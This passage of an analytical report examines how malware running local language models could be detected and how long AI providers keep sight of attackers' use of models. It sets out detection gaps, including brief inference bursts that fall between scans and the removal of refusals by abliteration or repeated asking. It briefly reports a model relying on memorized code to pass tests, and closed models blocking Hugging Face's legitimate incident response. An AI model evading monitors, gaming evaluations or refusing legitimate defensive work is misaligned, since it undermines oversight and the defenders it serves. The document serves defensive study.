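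*Behavior-Based Detection of GPU Cryptojacking* (2024) proposes detecting GPU miners partly by measuring how much the GPU's load varies. A miner tends to keep the load steady, while a game or a video editor makes it rise and fall.

Electricity and cloud bills are of limited help in detection. A miner that adds 50 watts around the clock uses 36 kilowatt-hours a month, which a careful household might notice but an office would not. Many rented cloud servers cost the same whether they are busy or idle, so the bill rises only if the attacker starts more servers.

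### Where the comparison fails

A miner's income depends on how long it runs, so it has to keep working and reporting results to a pool. A local language model can finish a useful task in seconds without contacting an outside server.

Suppose malware asks a local model for a 400-token script, and the model writes 20 tokens per second. The computer is under load for 20 seconds. Opening a large spreadsheet can keep it busy for as long. If a security tool checks the machine once an hour, the chance that a check falls within those 20 seconds is 20 ÷ 3,600, or 1 in 180.

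An agent that makes decisions throughout an attack is much more exposed. If it makes 300 calls with answers of the same length, writing the answers takes 1 hour 40 minutes. The model also has to read the result of each step. If each result adds 2,000 tokens and the model reads 200 tokens per second, reading adds 10 seconds per call and brings the total to two and a half hours.

| | One script | Agent making 300 calls | Miner |
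|---|---|---|---|
| Time under load | 20 seconds | 2.5 hours | As long as possible |
| Would hourly checks coincide with it? | 1 chance in 180 | Yes, at least twice if it runs without a break | Yes, unless it pauses |
| Extra electricity at 50 watts | 0.3 watt-hours | 125 watt-hours | 36,000 watt-hours a month |
| Outside contact | None needed for inference | None needed for inference | A pool |

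Using a local model to write a single script is hard to notice, but it is also less valuable, because an attacker can usually have a bigger model write the script in advance. A local model is more useful when it chooses each step based on the result of the last, but then it has to run for hours.

Those hours don't have to be consecutive. Malware that sorts documents could limit its work to the night, much as perfctl waits until a server is idle. An agent's schedule may be less flexible, because some of its steps depend on a user being logged in or another machine being on.

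Memory use is harder to limit. An 8-billion-parameter model quantized to 4 bits takes up 4 GB, which the malware either keeps in memory between calls or rereads from disk each time. XMRig uses a little over 2 GB to mine Monero, the usual choice of illicit miners, at full speed. But a 1.5-billion-parameter model needs only 0.75 GB, so not every local model would stand out more than a miner does.

The most important difference is probably that language models have legitimate uses on office computers. Hardly any company wants its computers to mine cryptocurrency, so a security team that finds a miner knows it has a problem, whereas a language model may be an employee's writing assistant.

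### Which signs researchers have tested

Local inference leaves several signs: large model files, gigabytes of memory claimed at once, inference libraries (software that does a model's calculations) loaded by an unusual program, and GPU activity on an idle machine. Most work on detecting these signs is about shadow AI, which is AI software that employees use without their organisation's approval.

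*Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) reports the most relevant test. Canale and Soulis built a Windows program that looks for AI agents once an hour, and tried it on one laptop with 12 simulated agents, three other AI components and nine harmless tasks, such as installing software packages. They repeated everything five times.

Two of the tests imitated local inference. In one, a program loaded a library with the same name as a common inference library. In the other, an agent used a server on Ollama's default port. The detector caught both in all five runs and flagged none of the harmless tasks.

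These results are encouraging but limited. Neither test ran a real model. The library and the server were stand-ins, so the detector was recognising names and port numbers rather than inference itself. None of the nine harmless tasks used local AI legitimately, which is the situation most likely to cause false alarms. With only nine tasks, the true false-alarm rate could be anywhere up to about a third.

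Canale and Soulis also tested two rules based on behaviour alone, not names. The rules flagged programs that had an encrypted internet connection and were running commands. Both missed the agent with the local model, because it had no such connection, and both flagged four of the nine harmless tasks.

No method detected an agent that ran for five seconds and stopped before the scan. Scanning every minute instead of every hour would raise the chance of catching a 20-second run from 1 in 180 to 1 in 3. Each scan took about 0.15 seconds and used about 0.4 seconds of processor time, so a company could scan every minute using about ten minutes of processor time per day.

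EDR products record activity continuously, so they have a better chance of catching a short-lived agent. If an unfamiliar program started and loaded an inference library, the record would remain after the program finished. Canale and Soulis expect continuous monitoring to catch such agents, but did not test it. They also found that their detector could not detect an agent inside a Linux virtual machine on the same laptop.

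Splunk has also published detection rules for local models. One, described in its *Detection* entry on model files, watches for new files with the usual names and extensions of language models. It has passed Splunk's tests on sample data, which confirm that it responds to the right kind of event. Splunk doesn't give a false-alarm rate, but lists developers, researchers and ordinary applications that store models as legitimate reasons such files might appear. The rule is off by default, and even when turned on, it doesn't raise an alert unless the customer changes the settings.

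Defenders can search for model files by size instead of name, but they need a sensible threshold. VentureBeat's *Your developers are already running AI locally* suggests looking for model files larger than 2 GB. That would catch a 4-bit model with 8 billion parameters but miss one with 1.5 billion.

The closest equivalent to watching for a mining pool is a rule in Splunk's *Detection* entry on DNS queries, the lookups computers make to find internet addresses. The rule flags lookups of model hubs such as Hugging Face. But malware needs to contact a hub only once, if at all, whereas a miner must keep contacting its pool. The rule also covers hosted services such as Anthropic's, so it would often flag ordinary chatbot use.

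The best evidence for GPUs comes from *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026), which studied a different problem, whether regulators could tell when someone was training a model. Rahman and Tajdari recorded nine simple measurements once a second, including power, temperature and memory use, on nine types of Nvidia GPU. When the work was not disguised, their classifier told training apart from inference, mining and other tasks with 98.2% accuracy. It wrongly flagged 3.06% of the other work as training, and it did almost as well with only five seconds of data.

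A 20-second burst of inference would therefore last long enough to measure. However, the test counted inference as harmless, so the 3.06% is not a false-alarm rate for detecting inference. With the same error rate, a detector for malicious inference would produce about 30 false alarms a day in a company where 1,000 computers each ran one GPU task a day. Classifiers trained on one type of GPU also did worse on others, especially consumer models, and many office laptops have no Nvidia GPU.

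| Sign | Tests | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| A large model file appears | Splunk tested its rule on sample data | No published rate |
| A program claims gigabytes of memory at once | Apparently none | Unknown, though games and design software do the same |
| An unusual program loads an inference library | Canale and Soulis used a stand-in library | None in nine harmless tasks, but none of the tasks used local AI |
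| A program uses a port associated with local models | Canale and Soulis used a stand-in server | None in the same nine tasks |
| The GPU is busy on an idle machine | Rahman and Tajdari tested for training, not inference | 3.06% for training, unknown for inference |

The signs should work better in combination. A large new file or a busy GPU is unremarkable by itself, but almost any company would have reason to investigate a program that nobody there recognises and that loads an inference library and 4 GB of data at three in the morning.

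Defenders also have more to examine after an attack if the malware used popular inference software. Programs such as Ollama and LM Studio can leave usage logs, and some keep readable copies of prompts on disk. Malware with its own inference code doesn't have to keep logs or prompts.

### What legitimate local AI does to these signs

Every sign in the table also appears when an employee runs a model for legitimate reasons. The more employees do this, the less a security team can infer from each sign.

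Imagine a company with 10,000 computers, one of which has malware that runs a local model. If 2% of the others run models legitimately, a rule that flags every computer running a model will produce 201 alerts, one of them for the malware. If the share rises to 20%, there will be about 2,000 alerts, still with only one for the malware. The rule detects models as well as before, but few security teams could investigate that many alerts.

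Splunk presents its rules for local models as a way to find shadow AI, which is AI software that employees use without approval and may feed confidential data. Most alerts will presumably end with a conversation about company policy, and a busy security team may come to treat them all as policy violations.

EDR vendors have also started to list AI software. According to Canale and Soulis, Microsoft Defender for Endpoint now discovers AI agents on company computers, but only products it knows by name, including Ollama and Claude Desktop. This is useful for an inventory but would not identify malware that carried its own model. If malware used an employee's copy of Ollama, the inventory would show only a familiar program.

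An organisation can keep these signs useful by deciding which AI programs it allows and on which computers. As with blocking model downloads, this is easier in an accounts department than in a software company. But even an accounts department will have to allow more exceptions as more ordinary applications, like Chrome, include their own models.

### The model's choices still have to become actions

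A language model produces only text, so the malware still has to carry out what the text describes. As with LameHug, those actions leave the same traces wherever the model runs.

Some security software looks for these traces in measurements taken by the processor itself. Intel says that Defender uses such measurements from its processors to detect ransomware as well as mining. Encrypting thousands of files puts a characteristic load on the processor, largely regardless of whether a person or a model wrote the encryption code. Malware that encrypts only a few carefully chosen files, as the NYU prototype did, would give such a detector much less to measure.

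*Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries* is more pessimistic, arguing that malware which relies on hosted models has an almost imperceptible footprint and that defences based on signatures or behaviour struggle with it. This is most plausible when the malware steals documents and a model analyses them elsewhere, since the victim's machine then shows only the theft. Local inference weakens the argument because the analysis also uses the memory and processor of the victim's machine.

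Legitimate AI agents are a bigger problem for behaviour-based detection. A coding agent reads many files, runs commands, installs software and starts other programs, much as an intruder does. On the laptop in Canale and Soulis' study, one behavioural rule flagged Claude Code, a real agent, but also an ordinary code editor and the Windows desktop program.

Defenders will therefore do better to look for specific actions than for general activity. A coding agent has no good reason to switch off the antivirus software, copy the browser's saved passwords or try one password on forty machines. Rules against these actions work without any knowledge of AI, and they would catch behavior like the Toronto worm's reuse of passwords across many machines.

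Such rules are least useful against malware that only sorts documents. It still has to send the valuable ones out of the network, but ten well-chosen contracts make a much smaller upload than a whole disk.

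## How far open-weight models trail closed ones, and how long the provider's view lasts

The strongest AI models are closed, meaning their developers keep the parameters private and sell access over the internet. An attacker who wants to use one has to send requests to a provider. But open-weight models reach the same level some months later, and models small enough to run on a victim's computer take longer.

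How long a provider keeps sight of a particular ability therefore depends on three delays:

- the open-weight lag, from the best closed model to an equally good open-weight one
- the size lag, from that open-weight model, which usually needs a server, to one that fits on a single GPU or a laptop
- the hardware lag, while ordinary computers gain enough memory to run it

### The open-weight lag

Researchers usually measure how far an open-weight model trails closed ones by finding when a closed model first scored as high on the same test. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months for hacking in October 2026. That figure is based on the score of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on Epoch's Cyber ECI, which combines about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks.

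On 3 December, Sebastian Raschka, an engineer who researches language models, calculated that open-weight models trail closed ones by about three months in general ability. Head Topics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, a Japanese news summary, explains his method. Raschka uses a single early version of an index from Artificial Analysis, because the testing company keeps changing its tests and scores from different versions aren't comparable. For each open-weight model, he counts the days between the public release of the first closed model that scored at least as high and the release of the open-weight model's parameters. By this measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind Claude Fable 5.1. Other major open-weight models were mostly two to six months behind when they came out.

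The lag then grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears, so Kimi's 64 days had become 93 by 3 December. If a new open-weight leader came out every 90 days, each 64 days behind at release, the average lag would be 64 + 90 ÷ 2, or 109 days. Release-day comparisons therefore make open-weight models look closer to closed ones than they usually are.

Epoch's figure is higher than Raschka's partly because it measures hacking rather than general ability. Epoch also published it before Kimi K3.1 Pro's parameters were available, so it may be out of date. Epoch's cyber index has included Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected organisations, while Raschka leaves out models that the public can't use. Epoch's approach is better for estimating how much of a head start defenders had, and Raschka's is better for comparing the models an attacker can choose from.

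Other measurements of hacking ability are closer to Epoch's. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), found a lag of 4 to 7 months in the summer of 2026, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. An issue of the newsletter Import AI, copied by 4o4-ai, describes a study that compared models by how long their hacking tasks would take a human expert. The study put GLM-5, an earlier Z.ai model, 5.7 months behind.

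Converting scores into months is less exact than it looks. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) reports an average gap of 8 points on Epoch's general index since January 2026. But Epoch AI finds that the leading models have gained 14 points a year since late 2024. At that rate, 8 points would take nearly seven months, though progress may have been faster in 2026. Edwards and Emberson also measure the lag from when the closed leader was not yet significantly better, which gives a shorter lag than requiring equal scores.

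Extrapolating the lag is even riskier. Doubleword's *Prediction* (2026) extrapolated the shrinking gap on the Artificial Analysis index in a straight line, which put it at zero around 3 December 2026. Raschka calculated a lag of 93 days for that same date. Doubleword's average lag across 18 benchmarks was a better guide, at just under five months with almost no change over time.

### The size lag

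The best open-weight models are far too big for malware to carry. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model, takes up about 1.56 TB. Mozilla lists a setup of 64 or more AI chips for running it. An attacker could rent that much hardware but is very unlikely to find it idle on a victim's network.

In August 2025, Epoch AI compared the best closed models with open-weight models that fit on a gaming GPU. According to a copy of its findings on Longterm Wiki, a single Nvidia RTX 5090, which cost less than $2,500, could run open-weight models that matched the world's best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. These open-weight models had up to 40 billion parameters, which take up about 20 GB at 4 bits per parameter.

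The 6-to-12-month lag includes the lag between open-weight and closed models, which Epoch put at about three months that October. The smaller size of the models therefore accounted for roughly three to nine months. Epoch warned that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in practice may be longer. Its list of work on open-weight models includes no update of the comparison since.

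More recent figures from Mozilla suggest a bigger gap. In September 2026, the best open-weight model of any size was three points behind the closed leader on the Artificial Analysis index. The best that fits on a single server was 10 points behind, and the best for a single GPU was 23 behind. Even a single GPU can be expensive. Inkling-Small, one of the single-GPU models, needs at least 180 GB of GPU memory, more than twice what the Toronto worm's model had.

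### The hardware lag

A 20 GB model doesn't fit on a typical office laptop with 16 GB of memory. It would fit on one with 32 GB, but with a memory bandwidth of 100 GB/s, a dense model of that size could generate at most 5 tokens per second.

Even when better laptops go on sale, companies replace their old ones gradually. If a company replaces laptops at a steady rate, then until it has replaced them all,

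share of laptops with the new memory size = years since it became standard ÷ years between replacements

If a company replaces each laptop after five years and buys only laptops with 32 GB from January 2028, half its laptops would have 32 GB by the middle of 2030. The date could easily be later if memory stays expensive.

The hardware lag matters less if infected machines share one model, as in the Toronto worm's design. There may be no lag at a company that already has GPU servers.

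### A worked forecast

We can start adding up the lags with AISI's tests, one of which simulates a 32-step attack on a company network with about 20 machines. AISI thinks the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, got part of the way through. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, got about as far.

The table estimates when a model on an ordinary office laptop might do the same.

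| Where the model runs | Basis for the date | Earliest | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's servers | Opus 4.5's release | November 2025 | November 2025 |
| A server the attacker controls | GLM-5.2's release | June 2026 | June 2026 |
| A gaming GPU (40 billion parameters) | 3 to 18 months after GLM-5.2 | September 2026 | December 2027 |
| A 16 GB laptop (8 billion parameters) | 14 to 28 months after the gaming GPU | November 2027 | April 2030 |

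The 3-month figure is the short end of Epoch's 2025 result. The 18-month figure is twice the long end, to allow for Mozilla's bigger gap and for small models that do better on benchmarks than in practice.

The last row assumes that the number of parameters needed for a given ability halves every 6 to 12 months. A laptop model has to be five times smaller than the gaming GPU's, which takes about 2.3 halvings, or 14 to 28 months. Waiting for laptops with more memory would not bring the date forward much, since only half the company's laptops in the example above have 32 GB by mid-2030. However, an attacker who happens to infect a 32 GB laptop could use the larger model as soon as it exists.

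On these assumptions, the provider's exclusive view of this ability lasted seven months against an attacker with a powerful server, and it lasts 2 to 4.5 years against malware that must run its model on an ordinary laptop.

The real date could fall outside this range. If small models are worse than their scores suggest, the last two steps will both take longer, so the errors would add up. A good agent harness could make the date earlier. The Toronto worm, for example, did well with a 2025 model on one GPU.

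Low speed may also delay the laptop version. AISI allowed each run up to 100 million tokens. At 200 tokens per second, a laptop would need nearly six days to process that many, unless its software could avoid rereading the same text.

The forecast also covers only part of an attack. GLM-5.2 stalled around step 11 of 32, so a laptop model that matched it would still need a person or a better model to complete the rest.

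### Why equal scores may not mean equal intrusions

*How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open-weight models trailed closed ones by 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks but by 8 to 10 months on private ones. Public benchmarks may understate the gap because developers can train, deliberately or not, on material that resembles them.

The market for training data probably adds to this. According to Interconnects, a newsletter about AI research, leading US labs pay enormous sums for new training environments (simulated tasks on which a model can practise), and trailing labs, often in China, buy the same ones later at a steep discount. A model trained this way may catch up quickly on the kinds of task those environments cover, but more slowly at operating in an unfamiliar company's network.

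AISI's results fit this explanation. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on 70 short tasks that each tested a particular skill, but nearly seven months behind on the simulated networks, where it had to plan a long attack. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer of those tests. The networks also had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the comparison doesn't measure stealth.

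The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 multistage attacks that drew on real incidents. According to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026), the model completed three of them at least once. This was Irregular's best result for an open-weight model.

Irregular also had GLM-5.3 look for flaws that testers had added to open-source software. In about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, the model used code it had memorized in training. Having memorized the original code, a model can spot what has changed, but this doesn't help with a company's private software. Irregular has seen closed models do this too, so memorization inflates their scores as well and doesn't necessarily change the gap between open and closed models.

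The tests may also understate what open-weight models can do. AISI did not try to maximize their performance, while a determined attacker could spend weeks adapting one model to one job.

### The case for a moving lead

If the open-weight lag stays roughly constant, closed models will always have some abilities that open-weight models lack. Attackers who want those abilities have to expose their requests to a provider, most likely in their own sessions rather than through malware. Defenders also get what AISI calls a "preparation time", when they can use the new abilities to find and fix flaws before attackers have an equally good open-weight model.

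Anthropic tried to use its lead this way in April 2026. It judged that Claude Mythos Preview was too good at hacking for general release, and gave it to selected organisations to secure their software, in a programme called Project Glasswing. According to jc-aiwiki's notes on Epoch AI's later review of the public evidence, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend on Cyber ECI, though the true figure could be anywhere from 3 to 13 months. The evidence for a leap was much clearer for exploiting known flaws than for finding new ones.

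Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that in May, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said China was 6 to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August, and by 1 October Anthropic had tested it on flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs websites' code. Kumari's *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built a working attack in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. That difference could easily be chance, so on this benchmark an open-weight model caught up in less than six months.

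Whether six months is long enough depends on how quickly organisations fix known flaws and users install the fixes. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received them. The model did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Mozilla develops Firefox in public, so anyone can read a fix before the update that contains it goes out. Publishing more fixes therefore gives attackers more to work from, unless the updates follow quickly.

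By June, some observers no longer thought closed models had a meaningful lead. Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that open-weight models had caught up enough to make restricting Mythos pointless. That was probably premature, because the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, released that month, and found it significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed US models. Uren's argument became much stronger once GLM-5.3 was available.

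### The case for a sufficient level

Closed models' lead over open-weight ones matters only to attackers who need the newest abilities. Malware may need only a fixed level of ability. Once a model that fits on the victim's machine reaches that level, providers permanently lose the ability to monitor that task, because even far better closed models would give criminals no reason to return.

Legitimate businesses already think this way. One investor told Axios that open-weight models would eventually handle 95% of companies' requests, leaving 5% for OpenAI and Anthropic. The research firm RedMonk also thinks that being good enough matters more than a model's raw ability. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に 「最高性能のオープンモデルはほぼ中国発」の理由* reports that RedMonk takes the Claude and ChatGPT models of November 2025 as one possible threshold, and thinks open-weight models reached it between April and July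 2026.

Even a small model is already good enough for some of malware's tasks. Chrome's built-in model, for example, can sort files and emails well enough to be useful to a thief. Providers have little hope of continuing to monitor this kind of work, because it won't get harder over time and nothing defenders do will make it harder.

Breaking into machines is different because defenders can make it harder. If they use the newest closed models to find and fix flaws, a model that was good enough to break in last year may fail this year. Small models are also still poor at breaking in. The provider's lead therefore helps defenders, but mainly those that install updates promptly. A small business that leaves its software unpatched for years gets no harder to break into, so an open-weight model that becomes good enough to break in will remain good enough during that time.

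### What OpenAI's worst-case test found

Before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make them. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained gpt-oss to be as good as possible at hacking. They had it practise on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a hacker breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text.

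The retrained gpt-oss-120b still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI had already judged that o3 fell short of "High" cyber capability, the level at which its policy calls for stronger safeguards. An internal advisory group reviewed the tests and agreed that the retrained model did not reach "High" either, even with OpenAI's own training technology. Wallace and colleagues say the results contributed to the decision to release the models.

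This test was more realistic than checking whether the original model refused, since attackers can retrain any model they download. But the result applies only to gpt-oss with the training methods and agent harnesses available at the time. Someone who builds a better harness a year later can get better performance from the same parameters.

A model can also fall short of "High" and still help criminals. The NYU ransomware prototype used the ordinary gpt-oss models, without any retraining.

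Later results don't contradict OpenAI's conclusion about gpt-oss, but they make it a poor guide to open-weight models in general. On Anthropic's test of exploiting compiled programs, GLM-5.3 took full control of the program in 4 of 100 tasks, where GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 had done so in none.

Kumari also describes a test of the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash. Given public information about a recent Chrome flaw and another known flaw, the model combined the two into a working attack. This took eight hours of the model's time, 20 minutes of a person's attention and $20.40 in fees. A developer who ran OpenAI's test on a model like this might well decide not to release it.

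### What developers can do before release

The most common safeguard, training a model to refuse harmful requests, does little once the parameters are public. Anthropic made an "abliterated" copy of GLM-5.3, altered to remove its refusals, and found that it could still do most of its normal work. Attackers may not need to alter the model at all. The unmodified GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's tasks, and The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking tasks set by the nonprofit SaferAI. DeepSeek's V4-Pro sometimes refused AISI's tasks, but AISI overcame the refusals by asking a few more times.

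Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that attackers have less to unlock. This is hard to do for hacking, because a model that is good at finding and fixing bugs has learned much of what it needs to exploit them.

According to @IT, Alibaba restricts commercial use of its largest open-weight model, which has 2.4 trillion parameters, but people who write malware are unlikely to respect the licence.

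Delaying the release is more promising. Until the parameters are public, the developer can still monitor how people use the model and fix problems. Abdullahi reports in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's parameters while it completed safety work. The delay did not make GLM-5.3 refuse Irregular's tasks, but it gave defenders some weeks to try the model before attackers could run private copies.

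RedMonk finds that the delay between announcing a model and publishing its parameters is generally getting longer, increasingly for commercial reasons rather than safety. Meta published Llama 2's parameters on the day it announced the model, took 96 days to publish Llama 3.1's, and never published those of the later Behemoth.

Holding models back also hinders defenders. When attackers broke into Hugging Face, the company asked closed models for help, but their safeguards blocked the requests, so it used an open-weight GLM model to respond to the attack.
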